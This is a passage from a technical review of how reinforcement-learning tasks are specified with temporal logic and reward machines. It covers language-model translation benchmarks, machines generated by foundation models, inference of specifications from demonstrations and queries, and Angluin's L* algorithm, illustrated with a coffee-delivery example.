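The third trace gives a useful question to ask the user: "Suppose the agent brings you the coffee and then steps on a decoration on its way back. Has it done what you asked?" A user who answers no wants A, and one who answers yes wants B. Asking about either of the first two traces would not help, and neither would asking "Should the agent avoid the decorations?", since the answer is yes under both readings. Software can find the third trace automatically by searching for one that satisfies B and not A, which is enough because every trace that satisfies A also satisfies B. The question is unnecessary if the episode always ends with the delivery.

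*LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMon, a 2025 tool by Cohen and others. LLMon has a language model generate several readings of a requirement and, like PICK, shows the user traces that distinguish them.

No trace over *coffee*, *office* and *decoration* can reveal the sentence's other ambiguities. The right proposition for "me" depends on where the person is, and "avoid" might mean not stepping on a vase or not passing within half a metre of one. The person may also have meant "avoid them if you can". If every route crosses a decoration, A and B both reject every delivery, so an agent trained on either has no reason to bring the coffee. Someone who would prefer coffee and a broken vase to no coffee needs a reward machine with graded rewards.

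### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Researchers can measure whether a translation is a valid formula, whether it has the right meaning, and whether its propositions match the environment. Language models do best at producing valid formulas. The table gives results from two tests published in 2026, one in *NeuroNL2LTL* and one by Andresel and colleagues.

| Test | System | Valid formula | Correct meaning |
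|---|---|---|---|
| *NeuroNL2LTL* | NeuroNL2LTL, a purpose-built system | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given five examples | 79.8% | 15.4% |
| | GPT-4o, given five examples | 78.2% | 14.7% |
| | NL2TL | 58.7% | 6.8% |
| Andresel and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 95.7% | 68.5% |
| | Mistral-Nemo, 12 billion parameters | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The small Qwen model scored higher, but the two tests used different sentences, so the scores don't show that it translates better. Andresel and colleagues used 70 pairs of sentences and formulas, mostly common patterns such as "this never happens" and "whenever this happens, that follows". The other test required translations that fit a given context, and a formula failed if either its operators or its propositions were wrong. That test also used general-purpose language models from 2024, and newer ones may well do much better.

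Automatic checks catch few wrong translations. The NeuroNL2LTL paper also tested whether each formula was satisfiable and non-trivial, much like the consistency and vacuity checks that engineers run on hand-written formulas. About 86% of all outputs were valid and passed both tests, but only 28% had the right meaning. At least 58% of the outputs therefore passed every check but described a different task from the one intended.

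Help with syntax can also make translations worse. When Andresel and colleagues added the grammar of LTL to the prompt, the share of Qwen's formulas that were valid fell from 95.7% to 57.1%, and the share that were correct fell from 68.5% to 34.2%.

The scores for meaning depend on a reference formula that somebody wrote, and a sentence can have more than one defensible translation. Andresel and colleagues take the requirement "every request is followed by a grant". The grant might come in the same step, in the next step or at any later step:

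- G(request → grant)
- G(request → X grant)
- G(request → X F grant)

They conclude that nobody can fully evaluate semantic correctness, because no authority decides which formula is right. The benchmark that English and colleagues built contains a similar case. One of its sentences begins "If deliver aid to the safe rescuer holds", without "always" or "whenever", but the reference formula begins with G, the operator for "always". Most people would probably agree that the rule should apply throughout, but a language model that translated the sentence literally would leave out the G.

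English and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier ones made the task look nearly solved. Published accuracies often exceeded 90%, but they usually measured only whether the lifted formula, which has placeholders instead of real propositions, was correct. The new benchmark has three settings (a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights), each with a list of the conditions its environment can report. When tested on it, nl2spec, NL2TL and several other methods lifted and translated reliably, but their accuracy dropped severely when the propositions had to match the environment.

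The search-and-rescue setting includes a deliberately misleading word. In most instructions "avoid" stands for G ¬, but here it is one of the agent's actions, so "avoid the gas leak" is a proposition. A translator that has learned the usual pattern will add operators that don't belong.

Each entry in the benchmark also includes one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it, so software can test a translation without comparing formulas. But two traces are a weak test. If the coffee task came with {coffee}, {office} as the satisfying trace and {coffee}, {decoration}, {office} as the violating trace, formulas A and B would both pass.

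A person with a new task usually has neither a reference formula nor reference traces. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls this an open problem and adds that asking users to resolve ambiguities reduces but does not eliminate errors of meaning.

### A language model that writes the detectors too

In ARM-FM, Creus Castanyer and colleagues hand nearly the whole specification to a foundation model, here a large model that accepts both text and images. It receives a description of the task and a picture of the environment, and generates

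- a reward machine, as a list of states, transitions and rewards;
- a labelling function, as Python code that checks for events such as picking up a key;
- a short instruction in English for each machine state.

A second model, the critic, comments on the draft, and the first model revises it, over several rounds. In any round, a person can take the critic's place and type a comment in ordinary English. Without a person, only the second model reviews the draft, and it may misread the task in the same way as the first.

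The generated machines reward subgoals, which carries the same risk as the 0.1 for reaching the coffee station. In one task, the agent gets 0.1 for picking up a key but loses 0.1 for dropping it, so it gains nothing by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. With γ = 0.9, doing so forever is worth (0.1 − 0.09) / (1 − 0.81), or about 0.05, while picking the key up once and keeping it is worth 0.1.

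Creus Castanyer and colleagues offer a short proof that such a machine preserves the optimal policy of the original task. It assumes that no cycle in the machine has a positive total reward, and that the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect without finishing. With discounting, these conditions are not enough. Take the office with two coffee stations again, where the nearer one leads to a delivery in twelve steps and the other to a delivery in nine. Suppose the machine gives 0.9 for the first coffee and 1 for the delivery, which meets both conditions. The returns are then

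- nearer station, coffee on step 3: 0.9 · 0.9² + 0.9¹¹ ≈ 1.04
- other station, coffee on step 5: 0.9 · 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ ≈ 1.02

The best policy now takes the longer route. With a bonus of 0.1, the shorter route stays best, so the size of each generated reward matters as well as its sign.

For the main experiments, GPT-4o generated all the machines, code and instructions. The agents trained in three kinds of environment:

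- **MiniGrid**, small grids with keys, locked doors and obstacles. On three difficult tasks, the agent with the generated machine came close to the maximum reward. The same learning algorithm without the machine made no progress. Neither did a version with a bonus for curiosity, or a language model that chose the actions directly.
- **Craftium**, a three-dimensional world similar to Minecraft, where the agent has to mine a diamond. It needs wood, stone and iron first, but the environment gives a reward only for the diamond. With the machine, the agent learned the whole sequence, while the baseline barely got started.
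- **Meta-World**, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as placing a puck on a shelf. With the machine, success rates were higher on most tasks than with a reward for completion alone.

The baselines in these comparisons had no reward machine, so the results show that a generated machine is much better than a sparse reward, but not how it compares with one written by an expert.

People also had to step in for some environments. In one MiniGrid task, the first machine had no transition for an agent that drops its key, and a person pointed this out. In another, the machine gave too few rewards, so a person advised the foundation model to "define intermediate rewards" and suggested entering new rooms as a sign of progress. In Meta-World, the machine had the right events, but its reward values led the robot to grasp the object and then not move it, so a person rescaled them by hand.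 For Craftium and the simplest MiniGrid task, the generated machine worked without changes.

In a larger test, Creus Castanyer and colleagues had several open models write specifications for 1,000 grid tasks, with no human corrections. Another language model judged whether the specifications were correct, and larger models did clearly better. One of them, Mistral-Small, was better at writing machines than at writing the code for the labelling function. The judge and one of the best generators were both Qwen models, so the judge could miss the kinds of mistakes that generator makes. These scores are weaker evidence than a comparison with reference machines would be.

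### Learning what the propositions look like

Code like this relies on a simulator's record of where things are, which a robot with a camera doesn't have. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues instead use their labelled recordings to train a neural network as the labelling function. The agent then uses the network to work out its own state in the reward machine and its rewards.

Their first environment, GeoGrid, is an eight-by-eight grid with a circle and a triangle in each of three colours. It has five propositions, one for each colour and shape. The recordings are 5,000 runs of 100 random moves each. The second environment, DrawerWorld, has a simulated robot arm that handles two drawers and three boxes, and it has eleven propositions. The researchers steered the arm themselves for 350 runs and never handled more than one box in a run.

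The value functions that the agent combines for reward shaping come from the same recordings. GeoGrid needs ten, two for each of its five propositions, which estimate how close the agent is to making the proposition true and how close it is to making it false. For "red or blue" the agent takes the larger of the two values, and for "red and triangle" the smaller. Ten functions are thus enough to produce estimates for about four billion different conditions (2^(2^5)), but the estimates can be wrong. An agent standing between a red circle and a green triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so its estimate for "red and triangle" is high even if the red triangle is on the far side of the grid.

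The trained agents nevertheless did well. In GeoGrid, the agent completed a fixed sequence of three objects every time, and in 94% of episodes it solved a task that required all six objects in a partly fixed order. In DrawerWorld, the agent held up the red box for an average of 1,538 steps, compared with 736 in the best recorded run. It learned to pick up all three boxes in order, although no recording showed this. It succeeded 61% of the time on a task that required finding the green box, which might be in a closed drawer.

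For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a network to predict each task's reward directly from the same recordings, without propositions or a reward machine. In DrawerWorld, an agent trained with this network earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward according to the true labels.

People still have to define the propositions, even when a system learns them from data. Li and colleagues labelled the recordings with a hand-written program, though they suggest that people could do the labelling. Labelling every step in GeoGrid would take 2.5 million yes-or-no judgements (5,000 × 100 × 5), most of them an easy "no".

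They also tested whether language models could write the machines for the four GeoGrid tasks, giving each model five attempts per task and checking every machine by hand. OpenAI's o3 got all 20 right. GPT-4o got 15 right and failed all five attempts at the six-object task, for which the researchers' own machine has 10 states and 18 transitions. Each failed machine had a single wrong transition, an error a reader can easily miss.

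The descriptions in this test were far more precise than ordinary speech. The prompt specified when to give the reward, how large it should be, when to end the episode and what to do otherwise, rather than just saying "go to a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one". Its writer had already settled the questions that "bring me coffee and avoid the decorations" leaves open. Even careful writers make mistakes, though. Li and colleagues' paper describes one of the four tasks twice, once with the colours in the order red, blue, green and once as red, green, blue, and a language model could translate either description perfectly.

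### Labelling images with a vision-language model

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the labelled recordings with a vision-language model. A language model first generates one list of propositions for all the tasks in an environment, then writes a reward machine for each task. The vision-language model answers questions about recorded images, such as "Is the drawer open?". A small, fast network learns to reproduce these answers and serves as the labelling function. Since the answers contain mistakes, the agent keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming it knows the current one.

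Parac and colleagues used one open model, Gemma-4-31B, both to write the machines and to do the labelling. They tested it on twelve tasks across three environments: GeoGrid; a robot scene with a drawer, a window and two locks; and a three-dimensional room with coloured boxes and balls. They compared each generated machine with one written by an expert, counting the two as equivalent if they accepted the same sequences of up to 15 labels.

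| Method | Equivalent machines |
|---|---|
| expert's propositions, task split into parts | 120 of 120 |
| expert's propositions, one machine for the whole task | 87 of 120 |
| generated propositions, task split into parts | 114 of 120 |

In the split version, the language model writes a small machine for each independent subgoal, and software combines them. Splitting matters most when the subgoals can be completed in any order. The language model failed in all ten attempts to write a single machine for "open both the drawer and the window", but succeeded in all ten when it could write one machine for the drawer and another for the window. The six failures with generated propositions were malformed machines, for example with two arrows that applied at once. A program can detect a malformed machine before training, but not a well-formed one that describes the wrong task.

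The prompts contained a lot of expert knowledge, including descriptions of each scene, physical facts such as "the drawer must be unlocked before it can be opened", and sometimes rules for interpreting an instruction. For example, "Pick up the red box, then the green box, then the blue box" doesn't rule out picking up a ball in between. The prompt for that environment specified that any pickup out of order counts as a failure when the task sets a strict order. The result of 114 out of 120 therefore measures how well the model writes machines after a person has explained what the instructions mean.

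The quality of the image labels varied widely. In GeoGrid, the vision-language model was right 99.6% of the time. The robot scene was harder.

| Proposition | True in | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| drawer unlocked | 51.8% of images | 98.3% |
| window unlocked | 54.5% | 97.0% |
| cube in drawer | 17.0% | 99.3% |
| drawer open | 31.9% | 74.6% |
| window fully open | 36.1% | 59.0% |

The window was fully open in 36.1% of the images, so always answering "no" would have been right 63.9% of the time, more often than the model was.

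The next table gives the share of episodes in which the trained agents succeeded or, for the one task that repeats, the share of cycles they completed. The baselines either imitated the recordings or used the vision-language model to judge the whole task, without a reward machine.

| Tasks | Best baseline | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoGrid, four tasks | 0.00 to 0.34 | 0.95 to 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
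| open drawer and window | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| close and lock both | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| put cube in drawer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| put cube in drawer, open window | 0.02 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| coloured boxes and balls, four tasks | 0.18 to 0.44 | 0.56 to 0.93 | 0.58 to 0.93 |

Wrong labels mattered much less than one would expect from the error rates, except in the task of closing and locking both the drawer and the window, the only task in which the agent had to recognise that they were closed. With the same labels but a different learning algorithm, success on that task rose to 0.92. In a separate GeoGrid experiment, agents with labels from the vision-language model did as well as Ground-Compose-Reinforce agents with correct labels. For simple, clearly visible propositions, a general-purpose model can apparently replace millions of human labels.

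However, all the agents in the table trained on the expert's propositions and machines rather than the generated ones. Parac and colleagues tested the translation and the training separately, so they have no results for the full process from sentence to behaviour. Because 114 of the generated machines were equivalent to the expert's, agents trained on the generated machines would probably perform similarly on most tasks.

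### What people still have to supply

A language model can contribute knowledge of how to do a task. The goal in the Craftium prompt was a diamond, and GPT-4o added wood, stone and iron because it had learned about Minecraft-like games from its training data. It can't learn from that data whether a particular person minds a vase being broken after the delivery. If neither the person's instruction nor a follow-up question settles this, the reward machine will contain a guess.

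A language model might still correctly guess what a person left out. Most people dislike broken vases, so the model could suggest adding *decoration* to the vocabulary even when the instruction is only "bring me coffee". This would help with an omission that neither a formula nor a set of judged traces can reveal. The prompt in RM-VLM discourages such suggestions, though, because it limits the request to propositions that the tasks refer to directly. That keeps the machines small but leaves out everything the person forgot to mention.

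People also supplied scene descriptions, physical constraints, example images, labelled runs and corrected reward values. All of this requires someone who knows the environment well, and often reinforcement learning too. A person without training is unlikely to tell a foundation model to "define intermediate rewards".

None of the three projects tested whether non-experts could find a mistake in a generated machine. Li and colleagues checked their own machines, and Parac and colleagues checked theirs using a program and an expert's reference. Creus Castanyer and colleagues report that their machines are interpretable and easy to modify, a kind of claim that Siu and colleagues found untested in the temporal logic literature.

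The English instructions attached to each machine state in ARM-FM may help a user check the machine, but they could also mislead, because the reward depends on the transitions and the foundation model writes the instructions separately. For example, a state could have the instruction "take the coffee to the office without touching the decorations" but no transition for touching one. A user who read only the English would approve the machine, and the agent would receive no penalty for touching the decorations.

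## Inferring the specification from demonstrations

A person who can do a task can also show it to the agent. Software then looks for a formula or an automaton that explains these demonstrations, and the agent trains on that specification. The agent can then find a route that nobody showed it, whereas an agent that only imitated the demonstrations would copy the person's moves.

### Two deliveries and many explanations

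Suppose someone delivers coffee twice, and the labelling function reports these traces:

- { }, {coffee}, { }, {office}
- {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}

Both traces satisfy every specification in the table.

| Specification | What it permits |
|---|---|
| true | anything |
| F office | any run that visits the office |
| F coffee ∧ F office | both visits, in either order |
| F(coffee ∧ F office) | coffee first, then the office |
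| F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration | the same, without touching a decoration |
| "one of the two traces above" | exactly these steps |

Successful demonstrations can only rule out specifications that are too strict. However many there are, they cannot rule out a specification that every run satisfies. A run that the person marks as a failure could rule it out, but people demonstrating a task rarely include failures.

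The software therefore needs some other basis for choosing. Always picking the simplest formula would give "true", and always picking the strictest would give the last row. Both founding methods limit the candidates in advance and then reward strictness. One also uses a prior, which assigns each candidate a probability before the software sees any demonstrations.

### Counting clauses

*Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) builds every candidate by joining clauses of three types with "and":

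- G τ, for something that must always hold, such as G ¬decoration;
- π → F ω, which requires subtask ω if condition π holds;
- π → (¬ω₂ U ω₁), which forbids completing ω₂ before ω₁ if condition π holds.

People supply the propositions, the labelling function and the lists of possible subtasks and constraints, so the software only has to work out which clauses belong. If the conditions always hold, the coffee task becomes

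F coffee ∧ F office ∧ (¬office U coffee) ∧ G ¬decoration

This is slightly stricter than the formula in the table, because it forbids the agent from even looking into the office before visiting the coffee station. The templates cannot express the table's more lenient formula because they cannot nest one "eventually" inside another.

By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a formula φ given the demonstrations D is

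P(φ | D) ∝ P(φ) · P(D | φ).

The first factor is the prior. The second, the likelihood, should be the probability that someone carrying out φ would produce these runs, but that depends on the person and the surroundings. Shah and colleagues use a stand-in that requires no knowledge of either. A formula with N clauses allows 2^N combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them makes the whole formula true. If all combinations are equally likely, a run satisfies the formula by accident with probability 1/2^N. For a demonstration that satisfies both φ₁ and φ₂, they therefore set

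P(run | φ₁) / P(run | φ₂) = 2^N₁ / 2^N₂.

Each demonstration doubles the support for an additional clause it satisfies. A demonstration that violates the formula gets a small likelihood instead of zero, so a single mistake by the demonstrator doesn't rule out the correct formula.

Take two candidates for the coffee task:

- A: F coffee ∧ F office ∧ G ¬decoration
- B: A ∧ (¬office U coffee)

One of the priors shuffles the subtasks and then, with probability 0.7, links each one to the next in a fixed order. With two subtasks, "coffee first" and "office first" each have a prior probability of 0.35, and "no fixed order" has 0.3. Each delivery that passes the coffee station first doubles the odds of "coffee first" against "no fixed order". After two such deliveries the odds are 4 · 0.35 / 0.3, or about 4.7 to 1, and after ten they are about 1,200 to 1. They would be just as high if the person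 didn't care about the order and always passed the coffee station first because it is next to the entrance.

### Comparing demonstrations with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, take the surroundings into account. Let p be the share of the n demonstrations that satisfy a candidate, and let q be the probability that an agent satisfies it by choosing every action at random. A candidate with p below q scores 0. Otherwise its score is

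exp(n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]).

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the demonstrator's success rate differs from chance. The score follows from the principle of maximum entropy, with no assumptions about the demonstrator beyond how often they succeed. If every demonstration satisfies the candidate, the score is (1/q)ⁿ.

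The table compares A and B again, with made-up values of q for two office floors.

| Floor | q for A | q for B | Score of B divided by score of A, after two deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| station and office equally easy to reach | 2% | 1% | (2/1)² = 4 |
| station on the way to the office | 2% | 1.9% | (2/1.9)² ≈ 1.1 |

The result on the first floor matches the clause count. The deliveries on the second floor give almost no evidence about whether the order matters, because nearly anyone who visited both places would reach the station first.

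The score also tolerates exceptions. If one of ten demonstrations on the first floor visits the office first, A scores about 2.5 times as high as B. If one of twenty does, B scores about 200 times as high as A, so the software would infer a rule from a habit that the person breaks 5% of the time.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues prove that when the same demonstrations satisfy a series of candidate specifications, each a stricter version of the last, the strictest scores highest. A specification that allows only the demonstrated steps would therefore beat every other candidate that fits all the demonstrations. The list of candidates prevents this by leaving that specification out. In their experiment, the list contained 930 formulas built from four propositions.

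In that experiment, a robot on a small grid already had the task of reaching a recharging tile while avoiding lava. Five demonstrations conveyed one more rule: if the robot gets wet, it must dry off before recharging. The software found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds and computed q for only 172 of the candidates. The robot could then add the rule to its existing task with an "and".

Numerical rewards are harder to reuse. The researchers also inferred an ordinary reward for the simpler task of recharging and avoiding lava. It produced the right behaviour on the original grid, but after they removed one recharging tile, the path with the highest return went through the lava. This is a single constructed example, and the paper reports no test with users. A 2021 follow-up, *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte et al.), searches the much larger space of finite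 automata, though still with a small set of predefined propositions.

### Habits that look like rules

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021), an extended version of Shah and colleagues' paper, reports a test in which six participants set a dinner table. They gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces of tableware, while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the participants' wrists. The true specification required participants to keep their wrists away from the centrepiece, place every piece the meal required, and put down the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

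The inferred specifications were more than 90% similar to the true one. With the prior that links subtasks into chains, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With a prior that arranges subtasks in trees, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations contained an extra rule that the fork must come before the spoon, which participants had broken in only four demonstrations.

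Shah and colleagues classify such a rule as "extra" rather than incorrect, because a robot that follows it still sets the table properly. But if the fork is later missing, a robot that follows the rule can't place the spoon either. More demonstrations by people with the same habit would only strengthen the evidence for the rule.

The extended version can also learn from runs labelled as unacceptable. Shah and colleagues tried this with simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert acting as mission commander had marked as successes or failures.

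### A robot that shows runs to its teacher

A robot can also obtain examples of failure by performing a run itself and asking the teacher whether it was acceptable. Shah, Wadhwania and Shah (2020), in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks*, start with two demonstrations and use the same Bayesian method to form a belief, which assigns a probability to each candidate formula. The robot estimates the probability that the teacher would accept a run by adding up the probabilities of the formulas that the run satisfies. It performs the run for which this sum is closest to 0.5, because it is least certain of the teacher's answer there.

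If A and B are the only candidates, the odds of 4.7 to 1 after the two coffee deliveries give B a probability of about 0.82 and A about 0.18.

| Run the robot could show | Formulas it satisfies | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, then office | A and B | 1 |
| office, then coffee | A only | 0.18 |
| a run that steps on a decoration | neither | 0 |

The robot would therefore visit the office first. If the teacher accepts this run, B is almost certainly wrong, and the robot learns that the order doesn't matter. Another ordinary delivery would have made the robot even more confident in B. If no teacher is available, the robot tries to satisfy as much of its belief as possible, so it fetches the coffee first to be safe.

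To find such a run, software combines the candidate formulas into one reward machine, whose final states record which formulas the run has satisfied. It picks the final state with the most uncertain verdict and trains the robot to reach it. This takes more work than showing the teacher recorded traces, but the robot can produce a run that nobody has recorded.

Shah and colleagues first compared three ways of teaching in simulation. Robots received one to six additional runs after the initial demonstrations, with 200 trials for each number of runs. Robots that chose their own questions ended up closer to the true formula than robots that received only further demonstrations, and the gap widened with more runs. The robots that learned from demonstrations alone were about as certain but more often wrong. Shah and colleagues suggest that repeated, identical demonstrations made an overly strict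 formula look increasingly probable, as in the ten coffee deliveries.

They then tested the method with 27 people, 15 in person and 12 by video. Each taught a robot to set a table by giving two demonstrations and judging three runs that the robot chose. In the first task, the robot had to place five objects, with the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. In the second, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl, could add the knife and fork, and was not allowed to place the small plate.

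| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| participants | 21 | 6 |
| most probable formula exactly right | 14 | 2 |
| most probable formula wrong by one clause | 4 | 2 |
| median similarity to the true formula | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The similarity between two formulas is the number of clauses that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. The researchers average this over all the formulas in the robot's belief, weighted by their probabilities. The paper's introduction gives an average similarity of 0.86 over both tasks, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.82 to 0.92. The results section gives a median of 0.83, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.94.

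A similarity of 0.86 therefore does not mean the robot succeeds 86% of the time. In the three test runs after each lesson, no robot set the table incorrectly. The measure also weights all clauses equally. Compared with the four-clause coffee formula, a formula without the order clause scores 3/4, and so does one that allows the agent to break every vase. A formula that adds one unnecessary clause scores 4/5.

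The study shows that people without training in logic can convey a short task with two demonstrations and three yes-or-no answers if the robot has the right vocabulary. The robot had exactly one proposition for each object, and the researchers told participants what the finished table should look like. Every participant used the version in which the robot chooses its questions, so the evidence that this choice helped comes only from the simulation. Other researchers have learned automata from comparisons between two runs.

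### Finding the propositions in video

All these methods need a person to name the relevant facts first. Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, tried to find them in video recordings. Their method assumes that an expert spends more time at the subgoals of a task than anywhere else. It works as follows:

1. A neural network that has already learned to process images converts each video frame into a list of numbers.
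2. A clustering algorithm groups similar frames, and each group becomes a subgoal with one typical image.
3. A proposition is true when the current image is close enough to the typical image of its subgoal.
4. The reward machine gets one state for each subgoal and an arrow for each transition between subgoals in the recordings.

Baert and colleagues tested this on five tasks in which a simulated robot arm stacks or places two or three blocks. A scripted program controlled the arm in the demonstrations, although the paper calls them human demonstrations. The method produced the correct reward machine for all five tasks. Agents trained with these machines usually learned about as well as agents that had a hand-written machine and knew the exact position of every block. When the task was to stack three blocks, the agents with the hand-written machine earned higher rewards.

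The method is not guaranteed to find the right machine, and the researchers tuned its thresholds separately for each task. The demonstrations also have to cover every permitted order. One demonstration was enough for stacking three blocks, but placing three blocks in any order took six. Placing five in any order would take at least 30, because the first two blocks can be any of ten pairs, each pair leaves three choices for the next block, and a demonstration shows only one of these 30 combinations.

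Prohibitions are an even greater problem. A careful demonstrator never steps on a decoration, so no group of frames shows a broken vase, and the machine has neither a proposition for it nor an arrow to *failed*. In the template method, a person supplies the proposition *decoration*, so the software can detect that it never occurs in the demonstrations.

### Recovering a reward machine from an expert's choices

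*Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models* (Abate, Almulla and colleagues, 2023) infers automata from an agent's own rewarded attempts, so somebody must already have set up the reward. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) instead uses an expert's choices, without observing the rewards or the machine state. Its method is given the propositions, the labelling function and the environment's transition probabilities.

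Their idea is easy to see in the corridor of the coffee task, where the right direction depends on whether the agent has already been to the coffee station. If the expert acts differently on the same square after two histories, those histories must lead to different machine states. Formally, for two label histories σ and σ′,

if π(a | s, σ) ≠ π(a | s, σ′) for some state s and action a, then δᵤ*(u₀, σ) ≠ δᵤ*(u₀, σ′),

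where δᵤ* gives the machine state after a whole history. The software collects all such pairs of histories and passes them to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that meet a list of constraints. The solver looks for the smallest machine that keeps every pair apart. A further step then works out reward values that would make the expert's behaviour optimal.

Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers the true machine up to "policy equivalence" if the software is given the expert's choices for all histories up to a certain finite length. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in a given environment. On a floor without decorations, for example, a machine that forbids breaking them is equivalent to one that doesn't, so the inferred machine may be wrong on a floor that has them.

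The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the expert. The software must know the exact probability that the expert takes each action in each square after every history. The expert must also be optimal for an objective that adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so it occasionally takes every possible action, including bad ones. The data therefore include what the expert does after breaking a vase, which can't be learned from a person who never breaks one.

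In April 2026, the same researchers dropped the requirement for known propositions. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers the labelling function and the machine's transitions together, from the expert's choices after each sequence of squares. The software still needs a model of the environment and an upper limit on the number of machine states. The researchers prove that histories longer than

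|S| · u²

add no further constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is the limit on machine states. For a floor with 100 squares and a machine with four states, that is 1,600 steps.

Far shorter histories were enough in the experiments, which used two tasks on a four-by-four grid. In one, a robot carried goods from a pickup point to a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. With histories of up to nine steps, the software found 12 solutions, which differed only in how they numbered the labels and machine states. All 12 correctly grouped the squares into pickup, drop-off, danger zone and the rest. But the software can't name these groups, so a person would still have to recognise that "label 3" means danger.

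The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so Shehab and colleagues also developed a way to select them. The software samples machines that fit the data so far and looks for pairs of histories on which about half of these machines differ from the rest. It then queries how the expert would act after each history in the pair. The table gives the results for the second task, a patrol of four rooms.

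| | All histories | Selected histories |
|---|---|---|
| maximum length | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| pairs that must lead to different machine states | 414 million | 292,000 |
| memory for these pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| average total time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

Across 30 trials with samples of 200 machines, the selected histories led to the true machine in about 97% of cases. Random selection left an average of 378 candidates, compared with the 36 renamed versions of the true machine.

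Like the table-setting robot's questions, these target the points on which the remaining candidates disagree. But while a person can easily judge whether a robot has set a table properly, hardly anyone could state the exact probability of turning left after a particular sequence of 13 squares. With a simulated expert, the software can get that probability from the expert's policy. Shehab and colleagues describe their method as a foundational step and list learning from a limited number of runs as an open question.

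Simulated experts also lack habits such as putting down the fork before the spoon. A person may repeat an unnecessary step every time, and the software then has to determine whether it belongs to the task. The two dinner-table studies had to deal with this, but both gave the software a short list of propositions. The video and grid-world methods can work without one, but the experiments showing this used scripted or computed experts, so it is unclear how well these methods would work with people.

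## Inferring the specification from questions, comparisons and ratings

The table-setting robot could ask its teacher about runs it was unsure of, but it chose among formulas built from a short list of clauses. Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, needs no such list. It finds the smallest finite automaton for any task that a finite automaton can express, given the propositions and a teacher who answers correctly.

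### Learning the coffee task with L*

In L*, the learner can ask the teacher whether a given trace counts as doing the task (a membership query) or whether a proposed automaton is right (an equivalence query). A teacher who answers no to an equivalence query must also give a counterexample, a trace that the automaton misclassifies.

Take the task F(coffee ∧ F office), without the rule about decorations for now. Write n for a step on an empty square, c for a step on the coffee station and o for a step in the office, so that cno stands for {coffee}, { }, {office}. The software enters the answers in an observation table, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each row belongs to a trace, and each column to a way of continuing it. The software proceeds as follows:

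1. It asks about the empty trace and about n, c and o. All four answers are no, so it proposes an automaton with a single state that rejects everything.
2. The teacher rejects this proposal and gives co as a counterexample. The software makes c and co main rows, next to the empty trace, and asks about every one-step extension of them.
3. The empty trace and c both have the entry 0, so they look like the same state. But o leads to 0 from one and to 1 from the other. To separate them, the software adds the column "followed by o" and asks about the missing entries.

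| Trace | As it stands | Followed by o |
|---|---|---|
| **main rows** | | |
| empty | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 |
| co | 1 | 1 |
| **extensions** | | |
| n, o | 0 | 0 |
| cn, cc | 0 | 1 |
| con, coc, coo | 1 | 1 |

A table is consistent if main rows that look alike still look alike after the same further step, which was not true of the table in step 2. A table is closed if every extension looks like some main row. An extension that didn't would lead to a state the table doesn't list yet, so the software would make it a main row too. This table is closed and consistent, so the software can turn it into an automaton. Each distinct main row becomes a state: 0 0 is *no coffee*, 0 1 is *has coffee* and 1 1 is *done*. The extensions determine the arrows. For example, cn looks like c, so an empty step in *has coffee* changes nothing.

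The teacher accepts this second proposal. In total it answered two equivalence queries and 16 membership queries, one for each of the 17 different traces in the table except co, whose answer was already known from the counterexample.

The same procedure takes much longer when the task includes the rule about decorations. Here d stands for a step on a decoration. If the teacher again gives co as the first counterexample, the software proposes, after 23 traces, an automaton in which d sends the agent back to *no coffee*, from where it can still fetch coffee and succeed. The teacher then has to find a counterexample such as dco. The third proposal, made after 61 membership queries, is correct. In 38 of those queries the trace contains d, so the answer is no. A person who could write G ¬decoration would not have to answer those 38 queries individually.

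### Confirming the automaton

An equivalence query is harder for a person than any membership query, because it concerns infinitely many traces. The automaton that accepts runs in which a vase breaks still correctly classifies every run without a vase in it, so a person who imagines only good runs will approve it. Many participants in the capture-the-flag experiments seem to have imagined only good runs. Software can answer an equivalence query exactly, but only if someone has already written the correct automaton.

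The usual substitute is a large number of membership queries about random traces. Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, give the number for the k-th proposal as

(ln(1/δ) + k · ln 2) / ε,

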